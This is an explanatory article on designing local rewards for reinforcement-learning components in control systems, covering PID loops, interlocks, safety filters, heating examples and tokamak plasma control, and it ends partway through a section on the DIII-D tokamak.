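# Local Rewards for Learned Components Inside Engineered Control Systems

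## What is a local reward, and what surrounds a learned component in a control system?

A control system measures some part of a machine, building or chemical process and acts on it to keep it near a desired condition. Engineers design most controllers in such systems by hand. Over the past decade, researchers have also tried learned components, which are parts of a controller trained by reinforcement learning. In this method, software tries actions and learns to favour those that earn a high numerical score, called the reward.

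A local reward depends only on the quantities that one subsystem is responsible for. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple example for a learned controller of an air-handling unit, the machine that conditions and circulates a building's air. The controller was trained in simulation, and its reward is minus the squared difference between the room temperature and 22 °C. The reward covers only temperature, so fixed logic outside the learned component keeps the air fresh by overriding any action that would push carbon dioxide above 1,000 parts per million. The global objective is what the operators want from the whole installation (warm rooms, breathable air and presumably a tolerable energy bill).

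### Feedback, setpoints and PID

Control engineers call the physical system under control the plant, even if it is a single room. A sensor measures the plant, and an actuator, such as a valve, a motor or a heating element, changes it. The setpoint is the target value for the measured quantity, and the error is the setpoint minus the measurement. A controller uses feedback if it computes its next command from the error. A boiler on a timer has no feedback, so it burns for the same two hours even if somebody has left a window open.

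The crudest feedback controller is the on/off thermostat, which lets a room swing by at least 1.1 °C or so. Most industrial loops use a smoother rule, PID control (for proportional, integral, derivative):

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int_0^t e(\xi)\,d\xi + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

Here $u$ is the command, $e$ is the error, and the three constants $K$, called gains, set the strength of each term. The proportional term grows with the error. On its own, it leaves a heated room short of its setpoint, because a room that leaks heat needs steady heating and a proportional controller supplies steady heating only while some error remains. When Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues simulated a 3 °C fall in outdoor temperature, the proportional loop settled 0.33 °C away from its setpoint. The integral term adds up past error, so it keeps raising the command until the error is gone. The derivative term responds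 to how fast the error is changing. Heating engineers usually leave it out, because rooms respond slowly and the extra term makes tuning harder.

Even this well-understood rule goes wrong when its commands stop reaching the plant. The same authors simulated a heating controller that stayed on while the plant was off for eight hours overnight. The integral term kept growing, so after the restart it held the valve fully open and the room overshot its setpoint by more than 6 °C. Switching the controller off along with the plant kept the overshoot below 0.5 °C.

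Large plants arrange their controllers in layers. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes a regulatory layer, where mostly PID loops hold variables at their setpoints, and a scheduling layer above it that adjusts the setpoints to suit prices and demand. The fast controller that follows a setpoint is the inner loop, and the slower one that issues it is the outer loop. Robots commonly nest three loops, for motor current, velocity and position. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026) explains that loops too close in speed interact and can destabilise the machine.

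### Interlocks and safety filters

Other equipment does most of the accident prevention. *Control systems*, undated guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes two kinds. A trip detects that the plant has passed a limit and brings it to a safe state, for instance by cutting the power. A protective interlock prevents an operator or the control system from taking an action that might start a hazard. The term "interlock" can also cover both kinds, meaning fixed logic that blocks an action or shuts equipment down at a limit.

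HSE asks for protection that is sufficiently independent of the controller, and suggests separate sensors, wiring and power supplies. Independence matters because HSE's risk calculations count a failure of the ordinary controller as a possible start of the accident, so the controller cannot also count as a defence. HSE calls direct process control by a learning system "novel" and asks for an assessment of the risks, but that wording is probably old, since the references beside it that have dates run from the 1980s to the late 1990s.

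Domestic heating has the same division on a small scale. IEC's *Automatic electrical controls* (2026), the international standard for temperature-sensing controls, lists thermal cut-outs separately from thermostats and distinguishes cut-outs that reset themselves from those that someone must reset by hand.

A safety filter sits between a controller and the actuators, lets safe commands through, and replaces unsafe ones with safe ones. It is less disruptive than an interlock because it allows operation to continue. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) divides it into a monitor that tests the proposed command, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and a scheme for overriding the command when it fails the test. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) describe a 2016 incident in which a student pilot passed out while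 flying an F-16 through a hard turn. The aircraft's collision-avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The main controller in that case was human, but the same arrangement can be used with a learned controller.

### Reinforcement learning in the same terms

Reinforcement learning uses different terms for much the same loop. The state is the set of numbers that describe the plant at one moment, such as the room temperature, the outdoor temperature and the hour. The action is the command. After each action, the learner receives a reward, which is a single number, and the plant moves to a new state. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every state. A PID formula is also a policy, but an engineer writes it directly. In reinforcement learning, the engineer writes the reward, and training looks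 for a policy that yields a lot of it.

"A lot" has an exact meaning. Training tries to make the return large, and van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Separation of Concerns in Reinforcement Learning*, write the return as

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where each $R$ is the reward at one step and the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. (Where chance plays a part, the learner maximises the expected value of this sum.) Suppose the reward is minus the squared temperature error and $\gamma$ is 0.9. A policy whose next errors are 2, 1 and then 0 degrees has a return of −4 − 0.9 = −4.9. A gentler policy with errors of 2, 1.5, 1 and then 0 degrees has a return of about −6.8. Training would favour the first policy however much fuel it burned, because fuel is not in the reward.

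The Q-value of an action in a given state is the expected return from taking that action and following the policy afterwards. A learner with accurate Q-values for the best policy doesn't need a separate plan, because it can simply take the action with the highest Q-value. Process engineers often solve the same problem with the sign reversed, minimising a cost, as Bloor and colleagues do.

The textbook theory assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next, which is only roughly true in buildings. Room temperature sensors do not measure how much heat the walls have stored, so designers usually add past measurements, calendar information and forecasts to the state, according to Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues. No sensor measures what a neighbouring controller is about to do, either.

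### Two rooms and one boiler

An invented example with these parts is a small plant that heats two rooms. Each room has a heater, and both heaters draw hot water from one boiler. Each heater can deliver up to 3 kW, but the boiler can supply only 4 kW in total. A learned component drives heater 1, and a PID loop drives heater 2. A supervisory controller, the outer loop, sets the target temperature of both rooms, lower at night and higher before people arrive. Each heater also has a cut-out that shuts it down if it gets too hot.

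Leaving aside sunshine and the warmth of people and equipment, the temperature $T_1$ of room 1 follows a simple heat balance:

$$C\,\frac{dT_1}{dt} = \frac{T_{out} - T_1}{R} + Q_1$$

$C$ is the heat capacity of the room, $R$ is the resistance of its walls to heat loss, $T_{out}$ is the outdoor temperature and $Q_1$ is the heat from heater 1. Room 2 has an equation of the same form. If $s_1$ is the setpoint for room 1, the local reward for the learned component is

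$$r_1 = -(T_1 - s_1)^2$$

Room 2 appears in neither formula. The rooms are connected through the boiler, which imposes $Q_1 + Q_2 \le 4$ kW. On a mild day each room needs perhaps 1 kW and the limit has no effect. On a freezing morning each room needs 2.5 kW, so if heater 1 takes more than 1.5 kW, heater 2 can't supply what room 2 needs. Engineers call this coupling, which means that the actions of one subsystem affect the quantities that another subsystem controls. In real heating systems, moving one radiator's valve changes the pressure, and therefore the flow, at the other radiators on the same circuit.

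The cut-outs do nothing about the cold in room 2 that morning, because each one responds only when its own heater overheats.

### Four places for the learned component

In the two-room plant, the learned component is an inner loop. It replaces a PID controller and sends commands directly to the heater, so the reward has to provide all the information that the error signal used to provide. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues observe that learned components rarely replace conventional controllers completely. In one energy system they cover, a conventional low-level controller still adjusts the learned controller's actions to fit the limits of the storage equipment.

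The learned component could instead be the supervisor in the outer loop. It would choose the two target temperatures, perhaps every 15 minutes, and leave both heaters to PID loops. Brandi and colleagues, whose work the same review covers, let a learned component choose the temperature of the water supplied to an office's heating units. After training in a simulated office, it saved 5 to 12% of heating energy across four test scenarios. An engineer can easily bound such a component by confining its setpoints to a comfort band. However, a narrow reward suits a supervisor less well, because its choices affect both rooms.

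Residual reinforcement learning keeps the classical controller running and adds a learned correction to its command:

$$u = \pi_H(s) + \pi_\theta(s)$$

In this formula $\pi_H$ is the hand-designed controller and $\pi_\theta$ the learned policy, both computed from the state $s$. For heater 1, a PID loop would set most of the power and the learned part would add or subtract a few hundred watts. *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (2018) gives the algorithm, in which the learner stores only its own correction as the action, while the plant responds to the sum. The learner therefore treats the classical controller as part of the plant. *Production-Ready Automated ECU Calibration using Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the idea to engine control units, the computers that run vehicle engines. The classical part there can be a look-up table or a PID loop. The correction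 is small by design, so trial and error stays close to commands that already work, which makes training safer.

A tuner is the least intrusive of the four. It adjusts the gains of the PID loop that controls the heater, within limits an engineer has set, and never sends commands to the heater itself. A natural reward for it is minus the loop's accumulated tracking error. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a case study of a chemical reactor whose catalyst loses or regains activity over time. PID control with constant gains left large errors, while the learned tuner held the setpoints without any lasting offset. But constant gains are a weak baseline for a plant that keeps changing, and they left for later a comparison with gain scheduling, the established practice of changing the gains by a prepared rule as conditions change.

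Where a learned component sits in the control system matters most when its output is wrong. A planner or constrained controller can still check and correct a bad high-level proposal. *Physical AI* points out that a policy that commands motor torque directly leaves little room for correction downstream. Heater 1 is closer to the direct-torque case, with only the cut-out downstream.

### What people want and what trains the part

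A learned component needs a reward wherever it sits, and van Seijen and colleagues make a distinction that helps in choosing one. The performance objective specifies the behaviour people want, while the learning objective is the feedback signal that changes the learner's behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a single reward function often plays both roles, but it does not always serve both well.

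Their illustration is a robot on a 10-by-10 grid that has to collect all the fruit as quickly as possible. A reward of 1 on finishing the last fruit, and 0 until then, matches the performance objective exactly: with a discount factor below 1, the best policy is also the fastest. But finding that policy means solving a travelling-salesman problem, the notoriously hard search for the shortest route through a set of points. With $n$ fruits there are $10^{2n+2}$ states, so ten fruits give $10^{22}$. A reward of 1 for every fruit is a different learning objective. It is easier to learn from and can still produce a reasonable route, if not the fastest. It has a weakness of its own, since with a low discount factor the robot may have nothing useful to go on once the nearby fruit is gone. (They go on to give each fruit its own learner, with an arbitrator, a module that turns several preferences into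 one action, choosing the move.)

A local reward is a learning objective in this sense, and the operators' global objective is the performance objective. The test of $r_1$ is therefore how well the whole plant runs with the trained component in it, and a high score on $r_1$ is weak evidence of that. On the mild day, a policy that holds room 1 at its setpoint is fully satisfactory. On the freezing morning, the same policy can earn the same score by taking 2.5 kW, which leaves only 1.5 kW for room 2.

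In that case, the PID loop in room 2 has visibly missed its target, and somebody will notice. It is harder to catch an interaction failure, where the plant reaches an unsafe state even though every part met its own objective. Both rooms might be at their setpoints and neither cut-out tripped while the combined demand holds the boiler at full output for longer than is safe. This can happen because no part's objective covers the boiler's condition. Giving a learned component one narrow job therefore raises two questions. When does the division make its reward easier to write, and when do objectives that each look right separately combine into unsafe behaviour of the whole system?

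## What does a narrow objective take out of the reward, and what does it leave in?

Writing the reward for heater 1 in two ways makes the effect of the division easy to see. In the undivided version, the learned component looks after everything the operators care about, and its reward at each step might be

$$r_{all} = -w_1 D - w_2 P_1 - w_3\max(0,\,P_1+P_2-4) - w_4\max(0,\,H_1-H_{max}) - w_5\,|\Delta P_1|$$

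$D$ is discomfort, the number of degrees by which the two rooms fall outside a comfortable range while occupied. $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the two heaters' heat demands in kW, so the second term penalises heater 1's energy use and the third penalises demand beyond the boiler's 4 kW. $H_1$ is the temperature of heater 1 and $H_{max}$ is its safe limit. $\Delta P_1$ is the change in the heater's power since the previous step, a rough proxy for wear on its valve. An engineer has to choose all five weights $w$. The local reward from the first section, $r_1 = -(T_1 - s_1)^2$, has one term and no weights.

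Published rewards for heating and cooling often look like a shortened version of the undivided formula. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) weighs power use against how many degrees eight zones are outside the range of 20 to 26 °C. *ADAPT* (2026) adds a term for smooth operation. The coefficients in *ADAPT* were chosen by trial and error and are 20 for energy and either 5 or 3 for smoothness, depending on the form of the smoothness term.

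### Where the removed terms go

Three components now share responsibility for comfort. The PID loop on heater 2 takes over room 2, and can keep it warm only while the boiler has heat to spare. The learned component still heats room 1, but the supervisor now decides how warm the room should be and when. The supervisor's timing matters as much as its choice of temperature. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a house in Brussels with a heat pump. Their baseline was a conventional controller whose setpoint rose only when the occupants' comfort range tightened. Half of the baseline's discomfort fell in the two hours after such a change, because the controller was following a setpoint that rose too late. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe an established remedy, the optimum-start program, which starts heating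 as late as possible while still reaching the comfort range on time. It corrects its estimate by comparing the predicted warm-up with the actual one.

A narrow objective also takes energy out of the reward and leaves it to the supervisor, which chooses the setpoint. Suppose the thermal resistance $R$ of each room's walls is 10 °C per kW. Holding a room at 20 °C then takes $(20 - T_{out})/10$ kW, which is 1 kW when it is 10 °C outside and 2.5 kW at −5 °C. Any controller that holds 20 °C uses about that much heat, so an energy term would give the learned component very little to decide. Lowering the setpoint by one degree saves 0.1 kW, which is 10% of the heat needed when it is 10 °C outside. The argument is weaker for a heat pump, because the electricity it needs for a given amount of heat depends on how hot it has to make the water, so an energy term in the inner loop could still be worth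 having.

The reward doesn't need a term for overheating if the cut-out prevents it. To do that, the cut-out must have the right limit and a working sensor, and it must be able to stop the heater whatever the learned component commands. Even then, designers may have to put the term back in another form. In the energy-storage system that Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cover, the low-level controller's corrections gave the learner too little feedback during training, so the designers added penalties to the reward. They kept the low-level controller because penalties only change what a learner tends to do.

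No component in the two-room plant accounts for wear. If a room needs 1 kWh to warm by one degree, five minutes at the full 3 kW on the mild day warm it by less than 0.2 °C, so a policy that switches the heater between off and full power every few minutes loses almost nothing on $r_1$. Limiting how fast or how often the valve may move would solve this. Leaving the smoothness term in the reward would also work, but would add one weight to tune.

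Of the omitted terms, boiler overload is the worrying one, because no other part of the plant responds to the combined demand. If the engineer deletes the $w_3$ term and adds nothing elsewhere, the plant loses a protection that the undivided reward provided, however weakly. Either a limiter has to cap the combined demand, or the supervisor has to check that the boiler can satisfy both setpoints at once.

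### What gets easier

The most obvious gain is that the weights disappear, because multiplying $r_1$ by any positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. In the undivided reward, the balance between terms strongly affects the result, and in a study by Liebeskind and colleagues it mattered more than the choice of algorithm. They rewarded their learners with minus the energy used, minus a weight $w$ times the degrees outside the comfort range, and tried twelve values of $w$ between 0.02 and 2. At the lowest weights, the policy that earned the most reward was not to heat at all, which left the house about 7 °C outside its comfort range on average over two weeks. Energy use changed mostly between weights of about 0.05 and 0.4. At the largest weight, two reinforcement learning algorithms and a conventional method that plans with a model of the house differed by at most 2% in energy.

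Designers usually guess that number. A review that Liebeskind and colleagues cite found 68 different reward structures in 79 studies, with weights chosen by trial and error. *PIRS* (2026) calls reward design a recurring bottleneck in this field, because formulas rarely carry over to other types of building or other climates. The weights are also hard to interpret, because what a weight means depends on how the designer has scaled the term it multiplies. *Quantifying the Energy Floor* (2026) uses a reward with weights of 0.2 for comfort, 0.4 for energy cost and 0.4 for carbon emissions. The trained controller had no comfort violations, even though comfort had the smallest weight.

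Scaling the reward terms better helps even when the task is not divided. *Building2Building* (2026), a benchmark with thousands of simulated buildings, scales the comfort and energy terms using constants that depend on the building type and on how a baseline controller performs. Someone still has to choose the weight between the two terms, but one weight can then express roughly the same trade-off in every building.

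A local target is also easier to measure. A thermometer measures $T_1$ directly, whereas discomfort depends on humidity, air movement and clothing, and wear shows up only after months.

A narrow objective also shortens the delay between an action and its reward. With one decision every 15 minutes and a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty that arrives a day later counts for $0.9^{96}$ of its original value, or about one part in 25,000. A learner that must account for the next morning therefore needs a discount factor much closer to 1. Liebeskind and colleagues searched between 0.97 and 0.999. But with a higher discount factor, many more actions can affect each reward, so it is harder to work out which ones did. If the supervisor handles preheating, the learned component can optimize over just the next hour or so.

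The last gain is fewer states, and the fruit-collecting robot of van Seijen and colleagues is the clearest example. A single learner faces $10^{2n+2}$ states for $n$ fruits. If each fruit has its own learner, with a reward of 1 for reaching that fruit and 0 otherwise, each learner needs only the robot's position and its own fruit's position, which makes $100 \times 100 = 10^4$ states. For ten fruits, one problem with $10^{22}$ states becomes ten problems with $10^4$ states each, and all ten learners can learn in parallel from the same movements. A follow-up, *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), tested a version of this with one reward function for each of ten possible fruit locations.

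Raw state counts somewhat exaggerate the benefit of dividing the task because, as van Seijen and colleagues point out, a neural network can often compress a huge state space to a manageable size. The harder obstacle is finding the shortest route that visits every fruit, which is a travelling-salesman problem. Dividing the task avoids this problem by giving up on the shortest route. If the arbitrator always follows the learner with the highest Q-value, the robot heads for the nearest fruit, which is usually sensible but sometimes makes the whole route longer than necessary.

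They also measured the gain in learning speed in a simple video game where a paddle must catch a falling ball. One learner saw the whole screen and suggested a direction every second step. The other moved the paddle and saw only a small window around it. On the largest screen, this pair had settled on a policy after about 200,000 actions, while a single learner had learned nothing significant after 800,000. The low-level learner was quick because it had few states to learn. The high-level learner benefited from acting less often, which left fewer decisions between rewards.

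For heater 1, the local reward needs perhaps three quantities: the room temperature, the setpoint and the outdoor temperature. At 20 levels each, they give 8,000 states. The undivided reward adds room 2's temperature, heater 2's demand, heater 1's own temperature, its previous power and the hour, for a total of about 26 billion states. The comparison with the fruit is imperfect, however, because the value of reaching one fruit doesn't depend on the others, while room 2 strongly affects heater 1 as soon as the boiler runs short.

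### Five conditions

These gains depend on the rest of the plant, and five things have to be true of it.

The sensor has to measure what people care about. If the thermometer hangs directly above heater 1, the learned component can hold 20 °C there while people across the room sit at 17 °C. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* uses temperature as its measure of comfort because more detailed comfort indices need sensors that its test building lacked. Its reward therefore doesn't penalize a muggy room at 26 °C.

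A local reward for tracking a setpoint serves the global goal only if the setpoint reflects that goal and the plant can reach the setpoint. On the freezing morning, when it is −5 °C outside, heater 1 can hold room 1 at 20 °C only if room 2 settles at 10 °C. A supervisor with information about the boiler's limit could hold both rooms at 15 °C instead. Heater 1's local reward is at its maximum in the first case and poor in the second, so training on it favours the outcome that most operators would reject.

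Some other mechanism has to prevent the hazards that the reward no longer covers. Without its carbon dioxide override, the air-handling controller described in the first section could earn a high reward on a cold day by shutting out fresh air, because outdoor air needs heating.

The inner loop has to be much faster than the outer one. Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, recommends a factor of between 4 and 10, and warns that at about 3 or less the loops begin to interact and performance suffers. The lower limit is 4 because a simple loop covers 63% of the distance to a new setpoint in one time constant (the standard measure of a loop's speed) and 98% in four. Suppose the heater loop has a time constant of 30 minutes, and the supervisor checks the room and corrects the setpoint every 15. At the first check, the room has covered only 39% of the distance.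 The supervisor raises the setpoint again to make up the shortfall, and the room later overshoots. A supervisor that follows a fixed timetable avoids this because it doesn't react to the room.

Finally, the learned component needs limited authority, because its policy may be wrong in conditions that training did not cover. If heater 1 sticks at 3 kW on the mild day, room 1 warms toward 40 °C, and the heater's cut-out may never trip because the heater is working within its limits. If the learned component could only add or subtract 0.3 kW from a classical controller's command, as in the residual arrangement, the same fault would shift the room's temperature by at most 3 °C, and a PID loop's integral term would remove most of that.

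### When is holding a local target good for the whole?

Even when all five conditions hold, someone has to show that holding this target serves the operators' global objective. Process engineers have a theory for this, self-optimizing control, which is older than most work on learned controllers. *Self-Optimizing Control*, by Jäschke, Cao and Kariwala, surveys it. A set of controlled variables is self-optimizing if holding them at constant setpoints keeps the plant acceptably close to its optimum, even when conditions change. Skogestad's *Self-optimizing control* gives the example of a central bank, which is concerned with the whole economy but adjusts the interest rate to hold one variable, inflation, constant.

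"Acceptably close" has a precise meaning. Let $J(u,d)$ be the cost of running the plant with command $u$ under disturbance $d$, such as a change in the weather, and let $J^*(d)$ be the lowest cost possible under that disturbance. The loss from holding a particular variable constant is

$$L = J(u,d) - J^*(d)$$

where $u$ is whatever command the controller ends up giving in order to hold the variable.

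A small example from Halvorsen, Skogestad and colleagues' *Optimal Selection of Controlled Variables* shows how much the choice of variable matters. The cost function is $J = (u-d)^2$. For a heater, $u$ could be the change in its power and $d$ the change that the weather calls for. The best command is always $u = d$, which makes $J$ zero, so the loss is also $(u-d)^2$. The controller can't measure $d$ directly. Instead, it uses one of four available measurements, each with some noise $n$, and adjusts $u$ until that reading is zero. Disturbance and noise together satisfy $d^2 + n^2 \le 1$.

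For the measurement $10u - 5d$, the controller makes $10u - 5d + n = 0$, so $u = 0.5d - 0.1n$ and the error $u - d$ is $-0.5d - 0.1n$. The largest possible square of $ad + bn$ under the limit on $d$ and $n$ is $a^2 + b^2$, so the largest squared error here is $0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26$. The same steps give the other rows.

| Measurement held at zero | Error $u-d$ | Worst loss without noise | Worst loss with noise |
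|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1(u-d)$ | $-10n$ | 0 | 100 |
| $20u$ | $-d - 0.05n$ | 1 | 1.0025 |
| $10u-5d$ | $-0.5d - 0.1n$ | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| $u$ | $-d - n$ | 1 | 2 |

The measurement $0.1(u-d)$ is zero exactly when the plant is at its optimum, but it is by far the worst of the four when there is noise. It changes by only 0.1 when the command changes by one unit, so the controller has to move the command by ten units to cancel one unit of noise.

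A reward that works well in simulation can lead to the wrong command on a real plant. For example, a reward of minus the square of $0.1(u-d)$ equals $-0.01J$, so maximizing it in a noise-free simulator minimizes the global objective $J$. But if the real plant's sensor reads one unit too high, a policy that drives the reading to zero leaves the command ten units from its optimum. Averaging over many steps reduces the effect of fluctuating noise but does not correct a constant offset.

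The problem is the weak signal, though, and a better measurement of the same quantity fixes it. Jäschke and colleagues combine two of the readings by subtracting four times $10u - 5d$ from $20u$. This gives $-20(u-d)$, the same "perfect" target with a signal 200 times stronger, and its worst loss is 0.0425. Halvorsen and colleagues searched numerically for the best combination of all four readings and did only slightly better, at about 0.041.

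Halvorsen and colleagues derive the properties of a good target from the same analysis. Its best value should hardly change with the disturbances, the plant should be able to measure and control it accurately, and it should respond strongly to the command. If the plant holds several targets at once, they should not be closely correlated. Room temperature meets these criteria well on most days. People want roughly the same temperature whatever the weather, the heater affects it strongly, and a sensor error of half a degree only leaves the room half a degree from the desired temperature and wastes 0.05 kW.

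On the freezing morning, the fixed local target fails the first test. The boiler has reached its limit, so the best temperature for room 1 drops from 20 °C to perhaps 15 °C. Halvorsen and colleagues assume that the set of limits in force stays the same. They note that when it changes, the best setpoints can jump and engineers may need to control different variables. Their theory therefore supports a fixed local target only while the same limits apply.

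Another limitation that matters for learned components is that most of the theory of self-optimizing control concerns plants at steady state. The theory applies as well to a neural network as to a PID loop, because whether a variable is self-optimizing does not depend on the controller that holds it. An engineer can use the theory to determine that room temperature is a good variable to hold, but it provides very little information about whether a learned policy will reach the desired temperature smoothly.

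### Has the difficulty only moved?

A sceptic could argue that none of this makes the problem easier and that the hard part now falls to whoever chooses the setpoints and interfaces. A good deal of evidence supports this view. In the toy example, the choice of target alone changed the worst loss from 0.26 to 100. Skogestad quotes the chemical engineer Foss, who complained in 1973 that the central problem of process control is deciding what to measure, what to adjust and how to connect the two. Skogestad still considers it easy to choose badly. For example, constant speed is a natural but poor target for a marathon runner who wants the shortest time, because the best possible speed is a maximum that depends on the day. The runner can't reach a target set too high and loses time with one set too low. Heart rate may be a better choice.

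Skogestad observes that industrial plants usually have no layer that optimises the setpoints, so people choose them by hand or engineers build the economics into the control logic.

The interface between learned components can also need its own weight in the reward. In the paddle game, the low-level learner received an extra reward for following the high-level learner's suggestions. With no extra reward, it didn't follow them and missed distant balls. With an extra reward of 2, it followed every suggestion and overshot, because the suggestions were too infrequent for fine positioning. With an extra reward of 0.1, it caught nearly every ball.

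Still, choosing a setpoint for the supervisor is easier in some respects than choosing weights for the reward. A setpoint is in degrees, so a building manager can understand it and object to it, which is hard to do with a weight of 0.107. A new setpoint also takes effect at once, provided that the learned component receives the setpoint as an input and has trained over the whole range, whereas Liebeskind and colleagues ran a separate search of 128 trials for each learning algorithm at each weight. Engineers can compare candidate targets on paper before they train anything, as in the toy example. The single overall cost function that the sceptic might prefer also has difficulties. Skogestad notes that it would have to assign a value to robustness, meaning the margin that keeps a loop stable when the plant differs from its model. Separate layers can each have their own model and objective.

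Designers can't avoid choosing a weight by declaring an objective a strict requirement. Liebeskind and colleagues also trained learners that treated the comfort range as a strict requirement, using a penalty that rose automatically for as long as violations continued. The simulated house sometimes started outside its range and had no cooling, so no policy could meet the requirement. In every run the penalty rose to its preset ceiling of 100, which then acted as a weight that someone had chosen. These learners used 30 to 33% more energy than those with a fixed weight of 2.

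The division puts the trade-off between comfort and energy into a more convenient form, and the learner benefits from having fewer states to handle. It helps much less with limits that the parts share. On the freezing morning, someone still has to choose between keeping both rooms at 15 °C and keeping one at 20 °C while the other drops to 10 °C, and the local reward for heater 1 already favors one of those options.

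## How have rewards been divided in working plants?

Engineers have given learned components in working plants very different amounts of control. On several fusion machines, they merged previously separate control loops and trained one policy on a combined reward. In cooling plants and on a small satellite, they gave the learned component a narrower job and left the rest to existing controls.

### One policy for a whole plasma

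A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic fields hold a plasma, a gas so hot that it conducts electricity, away from the walls. Operators need to control the current through the plasma, its position and the shape of its cross-section. A tall, narrow plasma keeps its heat better but is unstable. Once it drifts up or down, the drift grows exponentially unless a controller corrects it. If control is lost, the plasma can put severe loads on the machine's structure.

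Classical tokamak control uses a separate feedback loop for each quantity. Tracey (2023) describes the design steps in *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a talk from Google DeepMind. Designers choose a combination of coils for each quantity, compute the coil currents in advance, design the feedback controllers, and then tune each loop, hoping it won't disturb the others. No sensor measures the plasma's shape directly, so a separate program estimates it from magnetic measurements during the experiment.

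In 2022, a team from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center replaced all this with one neural network on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. The network reads 92 measurements and the current targets 10,000 times a second and sends voltage commands to 19 coil circuits. The team trained it entirely in simulation. A classical controller still forms the plasma before the network takes over.

The single reward had to cover everything the separate control loops and their designers had handled. An early version had no term for keeping the currents in the two central coils similar. The policy used other coils to reproduce the effect of one central coil, which put electromagnetic forces on the machine's structure, so the team added the term.

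Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, revised the reward. For each quantity, the designer picks a "good" error, which earns 1, and a "bad" error, which earns 0.1. With their settings, an error $e_i$ earns

$$x_i = \frac{2}{1 + 19^{(e_i - good_i)/(bad_i - good_i)}}$$

with a cap at 1 for anything better than good. A weighted SmoothMax then combines the components:

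$$\text{SmoothMax} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,x_i\,e^{\alpha x_i}}{\sum_i w_i\,e^{\alpha x_i}}$$

The weights $w_i$ set the importance of each component, and $\alpha$ sets how much the total depends on the worst one. When $\alpha$ is zero, the formula is an ordinary weighted average. When $\alpha$ is well below zero (Tracey and colleagues suggest below −5), the total nearly equals the worst component, so the policy gains most by improving that component. A positive $\alpha$ would instead give more reward for improving the components that are already doing well.

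Suppose one policy drove both heaters in the two-room plant, with a setpoint of 20 °C, a good error of 0 °C, a bad error of 10 °C and equal weights. On the freezing morning, the boiler can hold both rooms at 15 °C, or one at 20 °C and the other at 10 °C. A plain average scores the even split 0.37 and the uneven one 0.55, so training would favour leaving one room cold. With $\alpha = -5$, the uneven split scores only 0.11, so training would favour the even split.

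However, the formula can give a higher reward for letting a room go cold. If a fault leaves room 2 stuck at 10 °C, the policy earns 0.16 with room 1 at 15 °C but only 0.11 with room 1 at 20 °C, although room 2 gains nothing from the colder setting. This happens because raising a component lowers the total once that component exceeds the total by more than $1/|\alpha|$, which is 0.2 here.

### Where the 65% came from

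The best-known result of Tracey and colleagues is an improvement of up to 65% in shape accuracy, achieved in simulation on the simple task of holding a plasma in the shape it already had. The 2022 reward treated a shape error of 0.5 cm as good and 5 cm as bad. Policies trained with it had an average error of 0.57 cm, about what one would expect, since reducing the error below 0.5 cm did not increase the reward. Tracey and colleagues tightened the limits to 0 and 2.5 cm, so that the reward was 0.71 for an error of 0.5 cm and 0.88 for an error of 0.2 cm. The average error fell to 0.20 cm.

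So the gain came from rescaling one component, but the same change made results worse on a harder task. In a "snowflake" plasma, the controller has to bring two X-points close together. An X-point is a place where the magnetic field in the plane of the cross-section vanishes and the plasma's boundary crosses itself. Policies trained from the start with tight limits on X-point error did worse than the baseline, averaging 1.20 cm of error against 0.67 cm. They rarely got the second X-point into place, so that component stayed near zero, and with a strongly negative $\alpha$ it hid any progress on the others. Training first with the loose limits and then with the tight ones reduced the error to 0.29 cm. Tracey and colleagues call reward design "an art", which seems fair, because a combined reward still needs hand-picked numbers, and in this case they also had to be applied in the right order.

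The tighter reward improved shape accuracy in simulation but not on the real machine. In simulation, the error was 0.18 cm, about half the 0.35 cm of a retrained baseline. In one real discharge each, the error was 0.86 cm with the tighter reward and 0.70 cm with the baseline. Tracey and colleagues suspect that the plasma's electrical resistance was near the edge of the range used in training. The snowflake was more accurate than in the 2022 experiment, with an X-point error of 1.74 cm compared with 3.66 cm, until the plasma became vertically unstable and the discharge collapsed 0.58 seconds after the handover.

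The 2022 policies left a lasting error in the plasma current. Tracey and colleagues greatly reduced it in simulation with an idea from classical control. They fed the network the average error so far, which acts like the integral term in a PID loop.

### DIII-D and EAST

The fusion company Next Step Fusion and its American partners applied the approach to DIII-D, a mid-sized tokamak in San Diego. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, trained policies that drive 18 shaping coils directly from raw magnetic measurements, 4,000 times a second. The reward has three components, for the plasma's boundary, its centre and its X-point, each with a good error of 0 and a bad error of 8 cm. A smooth maximum with $\alpha = -5$ combines them. Unlike the TCV reward, this one has no term for plasma current.

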